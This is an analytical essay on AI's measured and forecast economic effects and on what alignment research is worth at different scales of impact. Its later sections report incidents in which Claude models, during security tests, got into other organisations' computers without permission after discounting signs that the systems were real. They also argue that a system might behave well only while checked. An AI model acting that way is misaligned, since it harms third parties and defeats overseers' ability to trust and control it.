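Using AI has almost certainly added less to growth so far than building it has. The rise in TFP growth since 2023 is small enough that measurement error could account for all of it. Even if AI caused the whole rise, it would have made the economy only about 0.7% more productive over three and a half years, which happens to be the gain that Acemoglu's inputs give for a full decade.

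### Young workers and Danish offices

AI's effects might show up in employment data earlier than in productivity data, because a firm can stop hiring long before it has reorganised. Two studies have shaped the debate, and they appear to disagree.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to compare employment by age in jobs more and less exposed to AI. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same jobs did not fall similarly. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all of a firm's workers equally, such as a drop in sales. It is less able to rule out causes that hit junior staff hardest,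 which may include technology companies' cutbacks in those years after they hired too many people during the pandemic.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time. But their earnings and hours didn't measurably change, and the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

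The studies mostly measure different things. An employer who stops recruiting trainees employs fewer young people without changing the pay of existing staff. The Danish surveys were also from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much office work on their own. Soto and colleagues cite further evidence that AI is affecting young workers through slower hiring rather than layoffs. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has some effect on people early in their careers, although its effect on overall employment looks small.

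Announcements of job cuts are less useful evidence. In one count that Knightley cites, companies blamed AI for 24% of cuts, but AI can be a convenient excuse because investors like to hear that a firm is replacing people with it. Employment growth is weak, and Mutikani reports that US employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter, even as GDP surged. But Li notes that growth in the supply of workers has slowed along with growth in demand for them, which has kept unemployment near 4%.

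### What the figures can rule out

About four years after ChatGPT, the statistics could belong to the beginning of several very different stories.

| | Passing investment boom | Internet-sized boom | Early industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour now | Up, because of new equipment and busy firms | Up by as much as a point a year | Possibly no faster than usual |
| TFP now | Little change | Little change at first | Possibly little change |
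| The following decade | Growth falls back once investment stops rising | TFP speeds up for some years, then slows | Growth at least doubles and stays high |

Taken at face value, the current figures look most like a passing investment boom. Investment and utilisation account for most of the improvement in labour productivity, and TFP is weak. Demand also seems to exceed what the economy can supply. Prices for memory chips and other data-centre equipment have risen so much that, according to Carollo and colleagues, AI has helped push up overall inflation.

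But the figures would look much the same early in an internet-sized boom, as the San Francisco Fed's rerun of 1997 shows. In the early 2000s, technology investment collapsed while productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004. A crash in data-centre spending would therefore hurt shareholders and builders, but it wouldn't prove that AI's impact would be small.

The data show that AI has not yet transformed growth on the scale of an industrial revolution. That would require growth of at least 4% year after year, and US GDP grew by about 2.2% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026. The single quarter at 4.3% is weak evidence of sustained faster growth, since growth also reached 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and fell to 0.2% by the end of that year. Current growth is even further from explosive rates.

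Ordinary growth today doesn't rule out an impact as large as the industrial revolution's. Output per worker in Britain barely rose between 1760 and 1780, so we should expect ordinary growth in the early years of a slow transformation, as well as in the years before a fast one. One figure in the BLS release is slight evidence for a larger impact. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Labour's share should fall if machines are taking over work faster than people can find new tasks. But it also falls when profits jump for other reasons, and profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7% over the year.

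The next few years of data should be more informative about the smaller cases than the larger ones. In an internet-sized boom, TFP growth should rise from 0.7% towards the 2% of the late 1990s, and productivity should grow faster in industries that use AI heavily than in others. If neither has happened by about 2030, a passing boom will be the better explanation of the 2020s. A jump to 10% growth would be obvious within a year or two, but by then its cause would already be well under way.

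## What economists, AI researchers and forecasters expect

Economic statistics may not show how large AI's impact will be until it is well under way, so researchers have also asked people to forecast it. The most detailed attempt is a survey Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Most of the team work at universities, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago or the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events.

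The final sample had 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The questions took about eight hours to answer, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey.

### Three versions of 2030

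How fast the economy grows depends on what AI can do and what happens once it has those capabilities. To separate these, the researchers described three scenarios for AI capability at the end of 2030. Participants gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast the economy both overall and assuming a particular scenario had come true.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few original solutions | Labs with little human help improve solar cells | Years of research take months or days |
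| Software | Half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Prize-winning novels |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
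| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents could assume that firms would be slow to use it. A capability counted only if AI was as reliable as a professional and the computing it needed cost no more than the professional's pay. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% probability, and the public gave it 18.1%.

### Growth, jobs and wealth

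Each pair of figures in the table below shows a group's median forecast overall, then its median if the rapid scenario comes true. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in January 2025. The richest tenth of households owned 71.2% of US wealth in 2023.

| Group | GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | Labour force participation, 2050 | Wealth of the richest tenth, 2050 |
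|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% | 75% / 80% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% | 75% / 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% | 74.5% / 75% |
| Public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% | 75% / 80% |

The overall forecasts look like a continuation of the present, but 2.5% is fairly high for the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues cite two official long-run projections of 1.3% and 1.6%, which are low mainly because the population is ageing.

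In the rapid scenario, labor force participation falls to a level last seen before most women had paid jobs. The researchers attribute a little over half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They calculated this by taking the difference between the economists' 2050 forecasts for the rapid scenario (55.0%) and the slow one (59.2%) and applying it to today's adult population.

With fewer people working, GDP growth understates how much the economy has changed. The economists expect output per hour to grow by 4% a year in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid and by 2% if it is slow. Doubling the growth rate is just enough to count as an industrial-revolution-sized impact if the faster growth lasts, but no median forecast comes close to explosive growth.

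Economists most often said such capable AI would do so little for growth because firms take decades to make full use of a new technology, as they did with electricity and personal computers. Some expected trade wars, ageing and lower immigration to offset part of the gain. Others mentioned shortages of chips and electricity, or thought that growth above 10% could not last in a rich country because it never has.

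### What the economists disagree about

Two economists can give different growth forecasts because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues calculated how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of their spread.

They first turned each economist's low, middle and high forecasts into a full range of possible growth rates. They did this for the rapid scenario and for the slow and moderate scenarios combined, then pooled the results. For GDP growth up to 2030, the variance breaks down as follows:

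| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread is uncertainty that economists would have even if they all agreed. Almost all of their disagreement is about what AI would do to the economy rather than how fast AI will improve. The same is true for participation, wealth and the forecasts for 2050.

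Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). He compared published estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth, which ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Acemoglu, for example, was estimating the effects of chatbots, while the highest estimates were for machines that can do nearly everything.

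Both conclusions can be right, because they are about different groups of people. Disagreement about AI progress has little effect on the surveyed economists' growth forecasts because they typically thought even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. The most sceptical quarter gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and the most confident quarter gave it 20% or more. That gap of about 13 percentage points changes a growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid progress to add 30 points, the same gap would change the forecast by about four.

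The result is also less convincing for 2050 than for 2030, because the scenarios describe AI only up to the end of 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress may imagine completely different AI in 2045, and the calculation counts that difference as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the scenarios differently, but they doubt it mattered much, since most of the written explanations described similar capabilities. That is a good answer for the five years the scenarios cover, but Cunningham's explanation could still be the main one for the 20 years after that.

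### Could such capable AI add so little?

*Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026), a later draft, argues that the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario are hard to reconcile with their own models. Suppose that machines can do every task a person can, including physical ones. They start at 100 million, each doing the work of one person, and their number doubles every year. They soon outnumber human workers, and the total supply of labour then nearly doubles each year. If labour earns two-thirds of income, the textbook formula implies that doubling the labour supply raises output by 59%, even without new buildings or equipment. (Cunningham's draft gives a third, which seems to be a slip.) By comparison, the economists expect only 1.5 percentage points of extra growth.

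Slow adoption doesn't justify the low forecasts in his example. Possible output would be 32 times as large after five years, so growth would still become enormous if firms closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and possible output each year. The economists also don't seem to be averaging a boom with a disaster. Their pessimistic forecast for growth up to 2030, which they thought growth had a 90% chance of beating, was 1.2% in the rapid scenario and 1.0% overall. If they had thought rapid progress might wreck the economy, their forecast for the rapid scenario should have been lower.

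The best defence of the economists is that the rapid scenario differs slightly from what Cunningham describes. AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, and the rest could be weak links that hold back growth. The scenario also caps the cost of AI's computing but not the price of robots. A robot that can fix any sink will not replace many plumbers if it costs $2 million. These are good reasons to expect much less than 59% growth in 2030, but much weaker reasons to expect 3.5% in the late 2040s, after firms have had nearly 20 years to make robots cheaper.

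### How close AI already is

The survey closed in February 2026, and by the end of the year AI had passed some of the milestones. In the slow scenario, AI "rarely" produces original solutions to difficult problems, even in 2030. But Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own beat human experts on an AI safety research problem. That is only one problem, and the rapid scenario is far more demanding. Its examples are new materials for storing energy and cancer cures designed for individual patients, which need laboratories and trials as well as ideas.

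In software, the best systems often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which at least matches the slow scenario. They fall short of the rapid scenario because they still fail some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve. Robots are the furthest behind. They can do many physical tasks in controlled settings but are still far from able to repair the plumbing in an unfamiliar house.

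With four years to go, a 39% chance of the slow scenario now looks too high, at least for work done on a computer. The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to another panel in February 2026. That panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than respondents in the main survey did, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

We can see why from the economists' growth forecasts for the period to 2030, which were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the economists' probabilities gives about 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. If the probabilities were instead 10% for slow, 50% for moderate and 40% for rapid, the forecast would be 2.8%. Anyone who accepts the economists' view of how AI affects growth therefore has little reason to change their growth forecast when AI improves faster than expected.

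### Reasons the forecasts may be too cautious

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey showed charts of historical data next to the questions. Respondents also saw how an earlier panel of 361 experts had answered the question about AI progress. That panel's average for the moderate scenario was 47.9%, and the economists' average was 47.4%. This may be a coincidence, but the two answers are hard to treat as independent.

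Bayesian Investor, a blogger who was one of the superforecasters in the survey, writes in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that he expected to disagree with the others but was shocked by how much. He no longer had his survey answers, so he gives the ones he sent to the institute's other panel. In those, he put the probability of the rapid scenario at 49% and expected US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a range from 11% to 85%. Growth of 32% a year for 20 years would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5% a year.

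He suspects that many people imagined AI improving quickly until 2030 and then stopping. He also thinks predicting adoption from the history of electricity is a mistake, because capable AI could start and run new companies. These companies would have no old habits to change and could take customers from firms that were slow to reorganise. This is a gap in the usual argument about delays, although an AI-run manufacturer would still need permits, factories and suppliers.

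The sample of AI industry staff may also be unrepresentative, since 30 of the roughly 2,200 people on the industry list took part. Bayesian Investor wonders whether those who expected the most from AI were too busy building it to take part. He would have expected AI experts to forecast growth five or ten times higher for 2050. Nobody has tested this explanation, and his own forecast is so far from the others that the sample cannot explain most of the difference.

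Some readers had the opposite complaint. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink*, a blog post written with help from AI, argues that all three scenarios are too optimistic, because even the slow one includes literature reviews as good as a PhD student's. That criticism has become less convincing over time. The post's criticism of the questions' wording is more persuasive. People had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would choose in 2030, which is harder than saying how good they expect AI to be.

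### Those who expect much faster growth

People who expect AI to transform the economy disagree widely about when. In a podcast from around the first half of 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then at Epoch AI, estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was around 2060, and Barnett's was between 2035 and 2040.

Barnett's median estimate for reaching 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more. Part of the extra delay came from doubt about the economics, as he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would reach 30% even if an affordable AI system could do everything as well as a person.

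They agreed that most of AI's impact would come from doing ordinary work across the economy, and less from brilliant scientific research. Erdil's timeline was long because AI was still bad at ordinary tasks. At the time, Anthropic's Claude had taken about 72 hours to find its way out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had been trained on many guides to the game and could have explained the route. Models had improved far faster at mathematics than at carrying out a plan and adjusting it when something went wrong.

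Erdil gave Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, as a reason for this. Almost everyone can assemble a bookcase, because evolution has had a very long time to perfect the abilities involved. Few people are good at mathematics, which suggests that evolution never did much to improve that ability, so it should be easier for machines to overtake us there. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks on a computer, so Erdil's argument is weaker for office work than it was in 2025. It still seems right for physical tasks such as assembling a bookcase.

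Barnett also asked Erdil whether he kept revising his forecasts in the same direction. Someone who expects to shorten a forecast next year should shorten it now. Since November 2023, Erdil had cut his estimate of the time until AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30, but he replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to show a bias.

Neither of them expected growth as fast as Epoch AI's model, GATE, can produce. In the default version discussed on the Empiricrafting podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. The hosts, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, put the chance of that at about one in a thousand, and with 2027 about to begin, they are almost certainly right to doubt it. Erdil, one of the model's authors, has said that he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

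### What interest rates could add

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when they are wrong about the future. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish therefore used real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) to infer what investors expect. Halperin later helped write the Karger survey.

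If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save today, because an extra dollar will matter less to them by then. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings. A simplified version of the standard formula is:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (growth × how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer) + yearly chance of extinction

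If impatience is 1% and the multiplier on growth is 1, the real interest rate is about 3% when growth is 2% and there is no danger of extinction. It rises to 11% if growth is 10% instead, or to 8% if growth stays at 2% but the yearly chance of extinction is 5%. Long-term real rates were far below 8% when the three economists first made this argument in 2023, so they concluded that investors were not expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years.

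More recently, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined how interest rates on US bonds moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the theory above, they should have risen if the new models had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger.

This is useful evidence about what investors believe, but they may be no better informed about AI than the economists in the survey. In most markets, people who know better can profit by correcting a wrong price, but someone who bet on high interest rates in 2040 might wait 15 years to be paid, and would have little use for the money if AI had made everyone rich or killed everyone. The formula also relies on everyone sharing in the growth, but workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI may save more, which would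 push rates down. A rise in rates would now be hard to interpret, because AI companies are investing so much in data centres that their demand for money could raise rates whether or not the investment pays off.

### Forecasting something nobody has seen

People can forecast AI progress well in the short run. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for one test of AI research skills was 1.1, and the best score was 1.13. For a test of fixing software, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. Forecasters knew exactly what these tests measured, had recent scores to extrapolate from and found out within about a year whether they were right.

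None of the three groups has expertise that clearly carries over to forecasting growth in the 2040s. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about politics and world events that were settled fairly quickly, and economists have spent their careers studying economies in which people do most of the work. AI researchers know more about the systems but have no special knowledge of how fast hospitals or builders will adopt them. No one in any of the groups has lived through a change like the one in the rapid scenario. Their medians may agree because they all started from the same data on past growth.

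The forecasts for 2030 therefore deserve a fair amount of weight, because they cover only a few years and it takes time to build factories and reorganise firms, whatever AI can do. The forecasts for 2050 are much weaker evidence, particularly those that assume rapid progress. They are probably most useful for showing what economists won't rule out. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7%. Even in their overall forecasts, the upper end is 5%, as Bayesian Investor notes. So the typical economist in the survey, who is often cited as expecting little from AI, thinks there is about a one-in-ten chance that the US economy will then be growing at least twice as fast as it is now.

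## What alignment work is worth if AI's impact is small, internet-sized or larger

Even economists who expect little from AI allow some chance of much faster growth, so a funder of alignment research can't plan for just one size of impact. For each size, the value formula multiplies its probability (P), the chance that misalignment then causes a lasting loss (M), the share of that loss that the extra research prevents (R) and the size of the loss (L).

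### A worked example

Suppose a funder is considering a $10 billion programme of alignment research. At $500,000 a year for each researcher, including computing, the money would pay for 2,000 people for ten years, a large addition to a field of a few thousand. The numbers below illustrate how the formula behaves and are not estimates of the real risks.

| Size of AI's impact | P | M | R | L | Value (P × M × R × L) |
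|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than the internet's | 30% | 1% | 1% | $1 trillion | $0.03 billion |
| Internet-sized | 45% | 2% | 1% | $5 trillion | $0.45 billion |
| Industrial-revolution-sized | 20% | 3% | 1% | $340 trillion | $20 billion |
| Larger | 5% | 10% | 0.2% | $3,400 trillion | $34 billion |

The largest loss is the death of all 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, which is roughly the figure US agencies use when setting safety rules. This total leaves out the rest of the world and all future generations. The loss in the row above is a tenth as large, assuming people would be more likely to recover from it. For comparison, $5 trillion is about two months of US output. R is lowest in the last row because very fast progress would leave little time to use the research.

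The total is about $55 billion, more than five times the programme's cost. Over 99% of it comes from the last two rows, which together have a 25% probability. If the funder knew that AI's impact would be internet-sized, the programme would be worth $1 billion, a tenth of its cost.

L accounts for most of the difference between the rows, since it is 3,400 times as large in the bottom row as in the top one. Within the large cases, though, R matters more, because nobody knows it to within a factor of ten. If R were 0.01% in the last two rows, the total would fall to about $2.4 billion and the funder would lose most of the money. Doubling the probability of the largest case, and taking the added probability from the internet-sized one, would raise the total only from $55 billion to $89 billion. Growth forecasts help estimate P, so a funder who already accepts a modest chance of a very large impact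 would learn more from evidence about whether alignment research works.

R can even be negative. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as alignment research. It also helped make chatbots good enough to sell, and the sales attracted money for building more powerful systems.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for planning around something less dramatic than the last row. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" can include large effects, but they expect AI's effects to take decades. They also think it is a mistake to see AI as a separate, superintelligent species.

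Narayanan and Kapoor start by distinguishing between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, which happen at different speeds. A new model may do well in a medical exam within months, but a hospital needs a product that fits its records, staff who know when to overrule it and a regulator's approval. They expect adoption in work where mistakes are dangerous to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also think exam scores are a poor guide to economic impact, because the scores measure progress in methods, not how useful products are.

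They think ordinary controls will be enough, partly because they expect adoption to be slow. A firm would not let an AI system run its supply chain before the system had done well at smaller jobs, so a system that followed its instructions in absurd ways would fail long before it had much power. Firms can also restrict what a system has access to, record what it does, require a person to approve important steps and install automatic cut-offs. These methods don't require a general solution to the alignment problem, and banks and airlines already use similar ones on software and staff they do not fully trust.

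Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it whatever the cause. For example, fixing weaknesses in important software would help against criminals, hostile governments and misbehaving AI systems. They oppose drastic measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming and is hard to control, such as allowing only a few licensed companies to build powerful models. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, that restriction would reduce competition, concentrate power and leave many services dependent on one model, so they would all fail if it did. Fewer people would also be able to use AI to defend themselves.

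The point about drastic measures is a good one, and the formula should include the losses a policy can itself cause. But it hardly applies to alignment research, which wastes its budget and some talented people's time if it turns out to be unnecessary. A licensing system affects everyone and is hard to undo. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about licensing could still support a good deal of alignment work as insurance.

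### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a Substack reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether AI will make the labour market unrecognisable by 2035. It objects to the next step in their argument, which it describes as moving from gradual impacts to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. A technology can have gradual impact and still eventually need technical breakthroughs to control.

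A slow arrival gives people time to learn, but they still have to draw the right lessons. If a system behaves well in small jobs because it lacks the ability or opportunity to do harm, its record is weak evidence of how it would behave with more of both. Giving systems larger jobs only after they succeed at smaller ones filters out those that fail visibly, but not one that has learned to do well whenever someone is checking.

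AI developers are also an exception to slow adoption. A hospital may take 20 years to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research the day it finishes training. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, while few euro-area firms use AI significantly. The most capable systems therefore have the most freedom in the few places where adoption is fastest, which are also where a misaligned system could affect how its successors are built.

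A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, points out that the case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Likewise, alignment work to prevent misbehaviour that costs people money today is worth doing even if superintelligence never arrives.

### What alignment work buys at the smaller sizes

Recent incidents provide some direct evidence of the harm AI misbehaviour causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. All four happened during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the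 internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and continued with their tasks. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Finding the cases took a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of records that included the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The company found nothing else as serious.

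In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss a wider set of cases, including some at OpenAI. They note that AI safety researchers have mostly treated these cases as an alignment crisis that will get worse if agents learn to hide their reasoning. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that view and that of cybersecurity specialists.

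Anthropic's four cases partly support both camps. Correct network settings would have prevented all of them, whatever the models were inclined to do, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But people make configuration mistakes, and a model that stopped when it saw signs of a real company's systems would also have prevented the harm. If one test in 1,000 is connected to the internet by mistake, and the model carries on in one in ten of those tests, a company that runs 100,000 tests would have ten incidents. If better alignment meant that the model carried on in only one in 100, the company would have one incident, even if it made just as many configuration mistakes.

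The benefit of alignment work grows as firms give AI agents access to payments, customer records and machinery. If AI's impact is internet-sized, most of the useful work would be practical, such as training models to stay within the limits of a task, report their mistakes and ask before doing something they can't undo. By the illustrative figures, the benefit would not justify $10 billion of extra research. It could easily justify a smaller programme aimed at the most expensive failures, if companies were not going to do the same work themselves.

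### Whether companies would pay for it anyway

Companies have good reasons to pay for a lot of alignment work. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files is hard to sell, and a developer whose models break into strangers' computers has to investigate, notify the victims and explain itself to regulators. Anthropic paid for its own search. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally.

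An outside funder therefore has to subtract the value of what companies would have done anyway, which can be large. If a company would have fixed a fault next year, paying to fix it now gains only one year of safer products.

Companies have much less reason to prevent losses that fall mainly on other people. A firm worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, which is 0.03% of the loss in the last row of the table, so even a rational firm would spend far too little to prevent that larger loss. Jones describes the competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, according to Gilson (2026), a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on his work. Each developer expects the others to go ahead whatever it does and thinks it may be safer than they are, so it decides it might as well race too. All of them could be better off if they slowed down together. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs,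 the chips that run most AI systems, to pay for safety research.

Companies are also unlikely to pay enough for research whose results anyone can copy, or for independent checks that might embarrass them. Alignment work that protects a product's buyers will probably happen without charitable funding, but work on rare disasters, on systems several generations away and on verifying companies' claims probably won't, or not on the scale that the risks would justify. Outside money may therefore do the least good where alignment is most obviously useful.

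### Why harm could arrive before growth

So far, the example has assumed that losses grow with AI's economic impact, but Jones gives a reason to doubt this. Although weak links slow down AI's benefits, a single broken link can be enough to do great damage. Jones's slides give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost because a rubber seal failed and would still have been lost if its engines had been ten times better.

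Jones's main example for the economy is AI that is superhuman at software engineering. It might add little to growth for years, because software is only a small part of what people need. But Jones warns that someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Banks, hospitals and shops all need payments to go through, so a failure of the financial system would stop work that has nothing to do with software.

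If this is right, the top rows of the table understate the risk. If AI in the two smaller cases also had a 0.1% chance of causing a loss of $340 trillion, and the research could prevent 1% of it, the programme would be worth about $2.6 billion more. That is more than five times what the two rows contribute now. Someone confident that AI would have a modest effect on growth could not conclude from that alone that its risks were modest.

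The argument has two limits. First, people repair broken links and find ways around them, so an attack on payments would do far more damage in its first week than in the following decade. The kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would shorten the disruption. Second, Jones's examples are mostly about misuse, where the model does what its user intends, such as helping a criminal attack a bank. Alignment research helps prevent misuse only to the extent that it makes models reliably refuse what their developers have forbidden, and security work or better laboratory safeguards may help more.

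Output is also a poor measure of the losses because an economy can produce more while its members lose health, trust or control over their own lives. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that prices and GDP may diverge sharply from what benefits people once machines can do most intellectual work. L should therefore measure what people would lose, and economic size is useful mainly as a clue to how much they depend on AI.

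### Putting a price on a small chance of extinction

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies economists' standard way of valuing lives to AI. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so a typical American should be willing to pay $100,000 (1% of $10 million) to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, spreading the payment over that period works out to roughly 5% of income a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19. The disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk, by his figures, and fighting it cost Americans nearly 4% of GDP.

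The full calculation depends on these assumptions:

- AI will arrive whatever people spend, and brings a one-time 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth 180 years of average consumption today. After allowing for ten years of ageing and a 1% annual discount, this falls to about 120.
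- Future generations count for nothing.

On these assumptions, Jones found that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He repeated the calculation 10 million times with different inputs, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it.

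The result looks too high by the paper's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, but if a life is worth 120 years' income, cutting the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth only about 0.4 years' income. People would be paying roughly four times what the safety is worth to them. The equations appear to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

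With the cost counted in full, the first dollar of spending buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. Zero would probably also be best in most of the 10 million runs. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount after the correction is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it is 15.8%.

The size of the risk therefore matters even more than Jones suggests, and estimates of it vary widely. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Franzen himself worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. In 2020, Garfinkel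 put the risk between 0.1% and 1% over a century. Under the corrected calculation, Hubinger's estimate would justify a spending programme larger than most countries' health budgets, while Garfinkel's would justify no spending.

Garfinkel still favoured alignment research, which can be reasonable partly because the assumption about what a year's GDP would achieve probably understates the value of early spending. It implies that the first $10 billion would remove only about 0.01% of the total risk, the low value of R that made the programme in the worked example a waste of money. In Jones's equations, the first researcher in a field is hardly more useful than the millonth. But in a field of a few thousand people, the first few billion dollars should remove much more of the risk, because they pay for the most promising ideas.

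A modest programme also needs to reduce the risk only slightly to be worth its cost. If preventing one American death is worth $10 million, then $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of extinction by three in a million. This is a better argument for alignment work than the large percentages of GDP. But no experiment could detect a change that small, so we can't check whether a programme achieves it. The risk Jones considers also includes misuse, such as engineered viruses, so some of the best ways to reduce it may not involve alignment.

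### Alignment as one of several problems

At the largest sizes, some people think that alignment decides everything. Either the first superintelligent systems are misaligned and humanity loses control for good, or they are aligned and solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this "all or nothing" view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They list several "grand challenges" that would come with very fast technological progress:

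- Whoever controls the most capable AI could use it to seize power.
- New weapons could appear, such as swarms of drones and engineered diseases.
- Governments would have to decide what rights digital beings have and who owns resources in space.
- AI could help people reason together or make it harder for them to find out what is true.

Aligned AI would help with some of these but would not solve all of them, partly because some will arrive before aligned superintelligence does. Others can be solved only in advance. For instance, countries may agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but refuse once one of them has won. A perfectly aligned system could also make the first danger worse, because it would faithfully carry out a would-be dictator's plans.

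Suppose a good outcome requires both that AI is aligned, which has an 80% chance, and that people handle everything else well, which has a 50% chance. The overall chance is 40%. Raising the chance of alignment by ten points adds five points to the overall chance, while raising the other by ten points adds eight. If the two chances were swapped, improving alignment would help more. The stakes are the same in both cases, so a large impact alone isn't enough to show that people should work on alignment.

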